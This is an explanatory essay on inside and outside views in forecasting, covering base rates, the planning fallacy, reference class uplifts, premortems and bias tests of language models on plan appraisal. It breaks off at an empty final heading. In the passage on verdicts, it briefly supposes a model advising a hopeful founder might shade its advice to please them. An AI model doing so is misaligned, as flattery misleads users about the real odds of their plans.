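# Do language models supply the outside view when asked to evaluate plans?

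## Inside view, outside view and how to tell which one an appraisal takes

People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a business, a research project or a policy will work. Taking the inside view means judging a plan by its own details, steps and story, while taking the outside view means judging it by the record of similar plans. The two views can lead to very different judgments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named them with Amos Tversky, explained the difference with one of his own projects.

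*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team that Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, of which about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years from a comparable stage. He rated the present team slightly below average. The members debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, but the education ministry had lost enthusiasm by then and the book was never used.

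Fox's own written estimate, like everyone else's, was around two years. He knew the record but didn't connect it to his forecast until Kahneman asked. Language models may likewise fail to use business survival rates and project overrun figures when they evaluate a plan, even though their training text very probably included them.

One project proves little, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke". He argues for the outside view because, in general, a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, while an inside-view estimate can fall outside that range altogether.

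### The terms, and the planning fallacy

The reference class is the set of past cases that an appraiser treats as similar to the plan. The base rate of an outcome is its frequency in that class. In Fox's reference class of curriculum teams, the base rate of finishing was about 60%.

The distinction goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that became a journal article in 1979. They separated "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about outcomes in similar cases. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. In planning, this leads to what they named the planning fallacy, the tendency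 to predict that one's plan will go better than similar plans have gone.

Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. But with ten independent disruptions, each with a 10% chance, there is only about a 35% chance that none of them happens. The outside view avoids this mistake because the record of similar past projects already includes the effects of such disruptions, so the appraiser doesn't have to guess which ones will happen.

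*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) extended the argument to managers, who tend to treat each problem as unique and to anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios. It also made the stronger claim that a forecaster who is equally good at both methods is much more likely to get a realistic answer from the outside view. The economist Robin Hanson reproduced that passage in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005).

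Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. (These means leave out four who still had not finished two semesters later.) Only 29.7% finished by their own best estimate. The students also gave a date assuming that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then. *Backward planning* summarises later research that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

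Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud as they estimated when they would finish a school project. Plans for the project made up 71% of the thoughts they voiced, past experience 7% and possible future problems 3%.

In a further experiment, researchers gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment and had some of them recall how they had finished similar work before. Recall alone made little difference. On average, those students finished 1.0 day later than they had predicted, compared with 1.3 days for a control group. Another group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and to describe how that might happen. Their average error was only 0.1 days, but their typical error in either direction was 1.9 days, no smaller than the control group's 1.8. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic and left others too optimistic, so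 their errors cancelled out in the average.

The last experiment is the closest to what a language model does, because the people predicting were not the ones doing the work. Observers read about control-group students and predicted that they would finish in 8.5 days on average. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Observers who saw only the student's plans, with no history, still predicted 8.0. So an outsider may well be too pessimistic, and there is no reason to assume that a model shares the planner's optimism just because it reads the planner's text.

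### Putting the two views together

The outside view is a starting point, and an appraisal should still give some weight to the details of the case. In two common situations, there is a definite answer to how much weight they should get.

When the outcome is yes or no, an appraiser can combine the base rate with evidence about the plan by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose 10% of similar plans succeed, which is odds of 1 to 9. The plan has a signed contract with a large customer, which is three times as common among plans that succeed as among plans that fail. That triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so the plan will still probably fail. An appraiser who forgot the base rate and started from even odds would have said 75%.

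The factor of three has to come from comparing plans within the class. A confident tone and a tidy budget don't improve a plan's odds if failed plans had them too.

When the outcome is a quantity, such as months or money, the tool is regression towards the class mean:

estimate = class mean + correlation × (the plan's figure − class mean)

The correlation measures how well forecasts of this type have tracked outcomes, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If a project is planned to take 12 months, similar projects average 24 and the correlation is 0.3, the estimate is 24 + 0.3 × (12 − 24), or 20.4 months. If the correlation were 0, the plan's figure would have no effect and the estimate would be 24 months.

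Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the method with a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. Few publishers know how well their forecasts correlate with actual sales, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the publisher could tell which of two manuscripts will sell more. If the answer is 80% of the time, a rough estimate of the correlation is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

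The formula assumes that forecasts across the class average out to the class mean and vary about as widely as the outcomes do. That assumption fails when planners share the planning fallacy. If every team in the class had also promised 12 months, a 12-month promise would be typical, so the right estimate would be the full 24 months and 20.4 would be too optimistic.

Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged the objection, which investors in particular will recognise, that regressed forecasts stay close to the average and almost never identify an exceptional success. They replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional.

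### What the usual scores measure

Most studies of language models as appraisers score the models' predictions, but the scores measure different things. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the plans it gives a 30% chance succeed. Average bias is a cruder measure, equal to the mean predicted probability minus the observed frequency of success. Discrimination is the ability to rank plans that succeed above plans that fail, regardless of the exact probabilities. It can be measured by pairing each success with each failure and calculating how often the success got the higher number, with ties counting half, so that guessing scores 50%. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

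Take ten plans of which one succeeds, and four forecasters.

| Forecasts | Average bias | Pairs in the right order | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every plan | +50 points | 50% | 0.34 |
| 10% for every plan | 0 | 50% | 0.09 |
| 28% for the success, 8% for each failure | 0 | 100% | 0.06 |
| 78% for the success, 58% for each failure | +50 points | 100% | 0.31 |

Two of the forecasters give every plan the same number, so neither ranks the plans at all, but one knows the base rate and the other is far off it. The bottom row adds 50 points to each forecast in the row above. This leaves the order unchanged, so the forecasters in these two rows both get perfect scores on any test of ranking. By Brier score, though, the bottom forecaster does much worse than someone who gives every plan 10% and knows nothing about the individual plans.

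Forgetting a base rate has much the same effect as adding those 50 points. A forecaster who starts from even odds when the true base rate is 10% multiplies every plan's odds by nine. A plan that should get 25% gets 75%, and one that should get 10% gets 50%, but the ranking stays the same. Having a model choose the better of two business plans, or reporting only how well its scores rank a set of start-ups, therefore can't reveal a missing base rate.

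There is an exception when the plans come from different classes. Suppose a promising plan comes from a class where 10% succeed and a middling one from a class where 50% do. The right estimates are 25% for the promising plan and 50% for the middling one, but a forecaster who ignores base rates will say 75% and 50% and rank the plans in the wrong order. Ranking tests over mixed classes can detect some of this neglect of base rates, though they rarely distinguish it from other causes of a poor ranking.

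Forecasts often rank outcomes well but are badly calibrated. The thesis students' predictions correlated at 0.77 with their actual finishing times, so they were a good guide to who would finish before whom, but they were still three weeks too early on average. Language models show a similar pattern when they forecast their own work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models whether they would succeed at a given task. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

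A low average bias doesn't prove that an appraiser took the outside view either. An appraiser who is pessimistic about every plan will look unbiased in any field where most plans fail, even without knowing any figures about that field. Average bias can also be low because errors cancel out, as the students' did in the computer assignment.

### Four signs of the outside view

Since no single score settles the matter, one has to look at the appraisal itself. Four things would show that a model has supplied the outside view:

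1. It names a reference class unasked.
2. Its figure for that class is right.
3. The figure moves its estimate for the plan.
4. The estimate reaches the verdict given to the user.

A model supplies the outside view unasked only if the question's wording doesn't prompt it to consider the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky noted that asking what a new product will cost to develop invites people to add up components, while asking by what percentage it will overrun its budget reminds them of other overruns. A researcher who asks a model how often such ventures succeed has likewise prompted it to take the outside view. The phrase "outside view" in an answer doesn't prove that the model took one, because the term is used loosely. Its meaning has become so broad that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace it with more precise terms, in an essay that the Effective Altruism Forum's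 entry *Inside vs. outside view* cites.

If an appraisal doesn't mention a figure, that is only weak evidence that the figure played no part. In the computer-assignment experiment, students with a two-week deadline predicted 7.9 days and students with a one-week deadline predicted 3.9, so the deadline plainly shaped their forecasts. Yet only 4.1% mentioned it when they listed their thoughts. A model's written reasoning could leave things out in the same way, so the accuracy of the figure and its effect on the estimate need separate checks. A wrong base rate can distort an estimate as much as having none. If a tenth of such plans succeed but a model uses a base rate of 50%, it will estimate a 75% chance of success once it takes the signed contract into account.

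We can test whether the base rate affects a model's estimate by changing the base rate while keeping the plan fixed. If the evidence about the plan triples the odds of success, the estimate should be 25% with a base rate of 10% and about 67% with a base rate of 40%. A model that gives an estimate of 60% both times has mentioned the record without using it, much like the students who recalled finishing past work about a day before it was due and still predicted that they would finish well ahead of the deadline.

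An appraisal's verdict may not follow from the figures it gives. Kahneman's team heard the figures, did not dispute them and kept going. A model could likewise put a plan's chances at 25% and still advise the user to go ahead. That advice may be sound, since a one-in-four chance is worth taking if success pays back well over four times the stake, but the user should be able to see that this is the bet. Barkan and colleagues found that models' own decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they had estimated, and went wrong because those estimates were too high. But those models were deciding whether to attempt a task themselves, and a model advising a hopeful founder might also adjust its advice to please the founder.

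### Which plans count as similar?

Calling a base rate "right" assumes that the plan belongs to one particular class, but any plan belongs to many. To predict a book's sales, Kahneman and Tversky considered other books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The broadest class gives the most reliable statistics but includes books that have little in common with the one being predicted. The author's own books are the most natural comparison but may be too few to show the range of possible sales. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise in this case. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) similarly tells planners to include enough projects for reliable statistics but to leave out any that differ too much from their own.

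A narrow reference class may contain too few cases to estimate a success rate reliably. A class "might be five cases or 500", according to McKinsey Quarterly. If the true success rate is 10%, five cases will include no successes 59% of the time, and an appraiser could conclude that such plans never work. With 500 cases, the observed rate will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true rate.

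Evidence used to narrow the reference class should also not be used again to adjust the estimate. Suppose 10% of all similar plans succeed, and 25% of those with a signed contract do. An appraiser may start from 10% and adjust for the contract, which triples the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, or start from 25% and make no adjustment for it. Starting from 25% and then tripling the odds gives 50%, which counts the contract twice.

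Appraisers also need to define the outcome. Kahneman's team finished its textbook, so the project counts as a success on Fox's measure, even though the book was of no use to anyone. Similarly, a start-up can survive for five years without repaying its investors. Two appraisers who quote very different success rates for the same reference class may therefore both be right, because they are measuring different outcomes.

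When a plan seems to have no precedent, it sometimes helps to compare a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but the percentages by which projects overran their budgets are easier to compare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, thinks this approach has limits. In a passage quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, he accepts that the outside view works better than the inside view on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", where optimism and unforeseen trouble are common. For problems with new underlying causes, he argues, people who try the outside view end up disputing which historical cases are similar, and the best available method is a cautious form of the inside view.

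That objection is strong for a forecast about a technology without precedent, but much weaker for a café, a software rollout or a new rail line. Flyvbjerg points out that most projects are new to the people who undertake them but rely on well-known technology. Planners of such projects can find a usable reference class, even if two careful appraisers would disagree about exactly which projects belong in it.

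## What base rates and premortems do for human planners

A planner who has found a usable reference class still has to use its record to produce an estimate for the plan. Reference class forecasting does this by correcting the plan's own estimate with the spread of outcomes in the class. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi developed the first official version for Britain's Department for Transport, which published it in August 2004 and required local authorities to use it when requesting funding for transport projects.

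### From past overruns to a budget

The procedure starts with the choice of a class. Flyvbjerg and Cowi grouped types of project that had a similar risk of overrun, so motorways share a class with bus lanes and cycle paths, and metros share one with high-speed rail. The next step is to find the distribution of outcomes in the class. For roads, they compared the final cost of 172 completed projects with the estimates. They found that 40% cost no more than 10% over the estimate, and 80% no more than 32% over.

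The planner then places the new project in this distribution. Unless there is evidence that the team estimates costs better or worse than its peers did, the new road's overrun could fall anywhere in it. The uplift is the percentage added to the estimate to reduce the risk of exceeding the budget to an acceptable level. Since 80% of roads overran by no more than 32%, a 32% uplift leaves a 20% risk, and a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. A funder who accepts a 50% risk adds 15% and budgets £115 million.

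| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

Flyvbjerg thinks the 50% level suits funders with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But the average overrun he gives for roads is 20.4%, which is higher than the median of 15% because a few overruns are very large. A funder who added 15% to every road budget would probably run short overall and would do better to add the mean.

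The uplift adjusts the promoter's own estimate. The engineers' estimate reflects the size of the job, and the reference class corrects for how wrong such estimates tend to be.

The engineering firm Ove Arup was the first on record to use the uplifts, in an October 2004 review of the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism. Arup thought the estimate looked rigorous, since it drew on a cost database and comparisons with other British light rail schemes. But with the rail uplifts applied, thePROJECT needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Based on past rail projects, the line was therefore more likely than not to exceed the promoter's total of about £320 million. Arup added that even the higher figures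 were probably too low, because the uplifts are meant for estimates made when a project is ready for approval, and the tram was at an earlier stage.

For some classes of project, the record is too thin to show how likely overruns of different sizes are. The British guidance gives IT projects an uplift of 10% to 200%, with no distribution. Someone planning a software system can learn from that range that overruns are common and sometimes enormous, but can't work out what budget would leave a 20% risk of overrun.

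### How far projects overrun

*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) has the largest set of figures, covering 2,062 projects. It compares actual costs (for 1,603 projects) and benefits (for 786) with the estimates at the final investment decision, adjusting for inflation.

| Type | Average cost against estimate (projects) | Average benefits against estimate (projects) |
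|---|---|---|
| Dams | +96% (243) | −11% (84) |
| Bus rapid transit | +41% (6) | −58% (4) |
| Rail | +40% (264) | −34% (74) |
| Tunnels | +36% (48) | −19% (23) |
| Power plants | +36% (100) | −6% (23) |
| Buildings | +36% (24) | −1% (20) |
| Bridges | +32% (49) | −4% (26) |
| Roads | +24% (869) | −4% (532) |

Costs overran by 39% on average across all the projects, but more than half of the projects were roads, so the average is a poor guide to a dam's likely overrun. The bus figures come from so few cases that they hardly count as a base rate.

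Errors in cost and benefit forecasts compound. Suppose a promoter expects a rail line to cost £100 million and bring £200 million in benefits. If the cost overrun and the benefit shortfall are both average, the line costs £140 million and brings £132 million in benefits, a net loss of £8 million.

Averages like these don't tell a planner how often projects go wrong, or how badly. Flyvbjerg suspects that planners neglect the spread of outcomes even more than they neglect the average, though he calls the evidence preliminary. People tend to set their ranges too narrow. In a survey he cites, finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return, but 67% of the actual returns fell outside them. A planner whose ranges are that narrow needs to widen them as well as correct the central estimate.

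### How accurate the method is

In 2006 there was almost no direct evidence that reference class forecasting worked, because hardly anyone had used it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found none that followed the method. Flyvbjerg relied partly on Kahneman's textbook team and partly on an experiment with new college students. One group of students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of others in their subject. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average expectation was 20% lower, though still overconfident. As with the students and their computer assignment, the average can improve without any individual forecast getting much better.

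*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) provides a better test. It uses records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two standard techniques: simulating a project many times with randomly varied inputs, and extrapolating from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

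Once an uplift sets the budget, the final cost is no longer a clean test of the forecast. If a road with a budget of £132 million ends up costing £130 million, the forecast may have been good, or the builders may have spent the reserve because they had it. Flyvbjerg acknowledges the second possibility and recommends tight contracts and cost control alongside the uplifts. Separating the two explanations would require comparing projects whose managers knew about the reserve with similar projects whose managers did not.

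### Honest error and strategic misstatement

The planning fallacy is an honest mistake. Promoters may also understate costs on purpose to get a project approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. He raised this in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, in reply to an article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman that attributed overruns to optimism. Lovallo and Kahneman answered that experts can keep making an honest mistake for a long time, since people often fail to learn from their own errors or anyone else's.

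Overrun figures can't show whether optimism or deceit causes the overruns, because both lead to low cost estimates and high benefit estimates. The figures do count against simple inaccuracy as the explanation. Errors from poor data should fall on both sides of the true value and shrink as methods improve, but the accuracy of transport cost estimates had not improved in 70 years.

Testimony gives more direct evidence of deliberate underestimation. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". When asked why their forecasts failed, forecasters mention strategic misrepresentation, changes of scope and bad weather, but not their own optimism. Psychologists would expect them to leave out optimism even if it were the main cause, because people don't notice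 it in themselves.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that honest optimism and deliberate misstatement both play a part. They expected optimism to dominate when little is at stake, and misstatement when a minister or chief executive must have the project. This is plausible, but it rests more on their judgement than on measurements of how much each cause contributes.

A third explanation is selection, which requires neither optimism nor lies. Suppose two possible tunnels would each cost £100 million, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate £80 million or £120 million for either. A ministry that builds whichever looks cheaper will pick an £80 million estimate three times out of four. The average estimate for the tunnels it builds is then £90 million, even though the engineers are unbiased. Eliasson and Fosgerau made this argument formally in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*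 (2013). Flyvbjerg describes the same selection as "survival of the unfittest", but thinks it makes bias worse rather than being a separate cause.

Someone appraising a plan can correct for all three causes at once by adding an uplift based on approved projects, provided that promoters don't react to it. A promoter who knows that the ministry will add 57% can submit a lower figure. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent bodies to check the forecasts and promoters to bear the risk of being wrong, with professional or even criminal penalties for those who repeatedly mislead.

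### What a premortem adds

Unlike base rates, a premortem addresses overconfidence through the details of the plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how to run one. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones they would normally keep to themselves. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded every reason. Afterwards, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

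Part of the benefit is social. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners to run on laptops in the field. A member who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours on those laptops. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein supports the technique with a widely repeated figure from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, people in the study who took an event as certain to have happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the researchers did not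 assess the quality of the reasons, so the study can't show that any more of them were correct.

Premortems seem to help because they treat the outcome as certain, and placing it in the past is mainly a convenient way to do that. If so, telling planners "this project will fail; explain why" should work about as well as telling them "this project has failed; explain why".

In a later experiment, which *The premortem* also describes, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students, under five conditions, assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. So a team will report more confidence if asked after it has repaired the plan than if asked before.

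Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, ran a smaller version in which 53 students rated a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Some then imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure. In a second experiment with 43 students, people working alone lowered their confidence about as much as groups did, although a study that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

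Neither experiment scored the students' confidence against an outcome, so they don't show whether a bigger fall in confidence makes a forecast more accurate. Two other studies come closer to testing whether premortems are useful. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results and checked them against what had gone wrong in the real project on which the exercise was based. *The premortem* reports that teams using the technique found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They also more often found the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project.

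The other study, Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017), tested 52 army cadets who planned and carried out six timed field exercises in teams. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military review, and took no longer to plan or to finish. In the thesis's other experiments, the control groups imagined a worst case, which is a tougher comparison. The premortem produced more reasons than imagining a worst case in one experiment, with 82 people, but not in another, with 72. Much of the effect may therefore come from making people think about failure at all.

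The reasons can also lean toward things outside the planner's control. In a series of studies reported in *Problems with Premortems* (2021), people doing a premortem became less overconfident, but they blamed the imagined failure more on factors such as weather or bad luck than on their own skill or effort. A founder who does this may worry more about the economy without getting better at selling.

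### Why reasons for failure are not a base rate

A premortem produces a list of ways a plan could fail, but the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely failure is. Ten game development teams in *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023) came up with 17.8 distinct reasons for failure on average. Estimating a probability from such a list requires knowing how likely each problem is and how the problems overlap. A plan with a shorter list can be much riskier. Thirteen independent problems with a 1% chance each give a 12% chance that at least one occurs, while three independent problems with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance.

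This is why a premortem can lower confidence without making it accurate. Suppose it takes 20 points off everyone's estimate. A founder who gives a start-up an 80% chance when 10% of similar ones succeed will now say 60%, which is closer but still far too optimistic. An engineer who correctly gave a routine upgrade a 70% chance will now say 50%, which is less accurate. Over many such upgrades, the engineer's Brier score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.25. The size of the drop depends on how vividly people imagine failure, and nothing in the exercise ties it to how often similar plans fail. The thesis students, for example, were still too optimistic even when they imagined the worst.

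Flyvbjerg lists premortems among the ways to take an outside view and get the base rate right. But a premortem can do that only if a participant happens to remember what happened to similar projects. When Kahneman was writing a textbook with a team, a premortem might have uncovered the risk that the ministry would lose interest. The team learned of the 40% failure rate among similar teams because Kahneman asked about them.

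Base rates and premortems work well together if the planner uses them for separate purposes. The track record of similar plans gives the starting probability, and the premortem finds things to fix. A fix should raise the estimate only as far as similar plans with that fix have done better. The same separation applies when a user asks a language model to imagine failure, since a model can list many reasons why any plan, good or bad, might fail.

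### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

With the uplifts, planners don't have to do the statistical work themselves. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, tried teaching people to do it. Volunteers estimated probabilities for geopolitical questions that would soon have definite answers. Some first took a short course that taught them, among other things, to look for a comparison class (another name for a reference class) and start from its base rate.

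Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, analysed four years of results. Forecasters who took a training course of less than an hour had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. If the untrained group scored 0.20, the trained group would score between about 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but the training took very little time and the gain appeared in each of the four years.

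Because the course also covered other habits, such as updating forecasts and learning from past mistakes, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. The forecasters had no plan of their own to defend, which puts them closer to a language model's position than to a founder's. The training might be less helpful to someone who badly wants a project to go ahead.

### Disputed figures, new projects and changing conditions

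Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, dispute Flyvbjerg's claim that optimism and deceit explain the overruns. Other sceptics attribute the overruns to changes of scope, difficult ground or rising prices. Flyvbjerg replies that planners know such things happen but underestimate them in project after project.

The dispute over what causes overruns matters little for a forecast, because an overrun caused by bad ground still adds to the cost. It matters more what the figures measure. If a city adds two stations to a planned rail line, their cost counts as an overrun even though the city got something for the money, so a city that sticks to its original plan may do better than the record suggests. Overruns also tend to be larger when measured from an early estimate, as the Edinburgh tram illustrates. Before applying a published percentage to a plan, an appraiser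 should check what it counts as an overrun and which estimate it starts from.

Planners more often object that their project is unique. The main professional bodies even use the word in their definition of a project. Flyvbjerg replies that California had never built a high-speed railway, but dozens exist elsewhere. Hong Kong's rail operator made the opposite mistake with its first high-speed line when it relied on its good record with urban and conventional rail, which are easier to build. The line ran well over budget and well behind schedule.

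Flyvbjerg also cites research in which IT project managers who saw their project as unique performed significantly worse than other managers. This might be because the belief stops them from learning from other projects, or because unusual projects are harder.

Flyvbjerg cites the Apollo moon programme. NASA's engineers estimated $10 billion, then raised this to $13 billion after the administration objected that they had assumed everything would work. The administration asked Congress for $20 billion, and the programme came in on budget. Flyvbjerg counts the extra $7 billion as an uplift for optimism. But there were no earlier moon landings to base it on, so Apollo is better evidence for making a generous allowance for trouble than for reference class forecasting.

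The strongest objection to the outside view is that conditions change. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss outcomes without precedent, and recent AI progress has tested it severely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who missed by the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

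Todd's own misses show that a planner can use the right history sensibly and still forecast badly. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts therefore landed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, the kind of compromise a planner makes when regressing towards a class mean. The faster trend continued. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He also extrapolated the wrong quantity. He admits that he treated gains in percentage points as steady when the rate of doubling was steady, which makes going from 10% to 20% as big a step as going from 2% to 4%.

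Detailed inside-view scenarios were not clearly more accurate either. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of very rapid progress, mostly predicted events too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. But its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

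The forecasts that Todd scored are also less independent than they look. A single burst of progress pushed up test scores, revenue and much else together, so the misses amount to one large surprise in one field rather than dozens of separate failures of the outside view. Forecasters also got some questions right. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

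An appraiser can partly guard against such surprises by checking whether outcomes in the class have been shifting over time. Transport costs pass that check easily, because overruns showed no sign of shrinking over 70 years. For a plan that depends on what AI will be able to do in two years, even a record from 2024 may already be out of date.

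## Tests of language models on invented cases

Researchers often test how language models judge plans by inventing the plans. They can then change one detail and keep the rest the same, and the outcome can't have appeared in any model's training text. But an invented plan has no outcome, so unless the prompt contains enough figures to work out the right answer, the test can show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether they are accurate.

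### A test for the planning fallacy

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases found in people. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a question that differ in one key detail. GPT-4o adapted the questions to 200 management scenarios, and the researchers compared each model's answers across the two versions. Scores run from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the human bias and 0 means it shows none.

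In the planning-fallacy test, a model chooses what percentage of time to allot to a project, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A second version of the question adds the percentage by which similar projects ran over. A model whose answer barely changes between the two versions counts as having the planning fallacy, because its answer remains optimistic despite the record of similar projects.

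The models did fairly well. The planning fallacy ranked 26th of the 30 biases by average score, and GPT-4o scored about −0.16, a slight bias in the opposite direction from people's. Anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls an estimate towards it, had an average score of 0.39. But all 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date.

The test can also make a model look biased when its first estimate already reflected the outside view, a flaw that matters for newer models. Suppose a model allots 50% of the available time and is then told that similar projects ran 40% over. If it estimated in the same way as those projects' planners, it should now allot 70%. But if it had already allowed for such projects running late, 50% may still be right. The options also stop at 100%, so a model that first allots 80% cannot choose the 112% needed to cover a 40% overrun.

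Two other tests in the set are relevant to plans. In one, the model is told that it has just joined an organisation to supervise a business activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time, and it estimates its own chance of success. Some versions add that it knows the activity well, will be closely involved, can make decisions freely or faces competitors. The test counts any answer above 50% as an illusion of control, and GPT-4o's average score was 0.15. This checks whether flattering details move a model's estimate away from a base rate, although a supervisor who knows the work well might do better than average.

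The other test uses a kind of evidence that founders like to cite. A model has to tell good candidates from bad ones and is told that between 90% and 95% of the good ones share some characteristic. One version adds that about as many of the bad ones have it, which makes it nearly useless as a guide, and the other version leaves this out. Models rated the characteristic as more important when they were given only the figure for good candidates, with an average score of 0.41 and 0.79 for GPT-4o. Some increase is reasonable, because the characteristic might have been rarer among the bad ones. Still, a model that appraised start-ups this way would give too much credit for characteristics that failed start-ups also have, such as a tidy budget.

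*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused all 30 tests on three models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Adding the key detail lowered the models' answers by an average of 4.3, 7.7 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. These averages combine 30 biases that push in different directions, so they don't measure the effect on planning in particular.

Huang and colleagues' scoring rule also conflicts with the purpose of the planning test. It counts a model as biased if the added detail moves its answer by more than ten points. That makes sense when the detail is an irrelevant number, but in the planning test the detail is the record of similar projects. A model that went from 50% to 70% after learning of the overruns would count as biased under this rule, while Malberg and colleagues would say it had avoided the planning fallacy.

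The same problem affects their attempt to remove bias by altering the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity once with guidance that similar past cases often predict future performance, and once with guidance that such cases "do not reliably predict future performance". For someone appraising a plan, the second piece of guidance is advice against taking the outside view. They then shifted the models' activity away from the first pattern and towards the second. This cut the measured judgment bias by about 28%, though Qwen also lost 19 points on tests of general ability.

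### Base rates in the prompt

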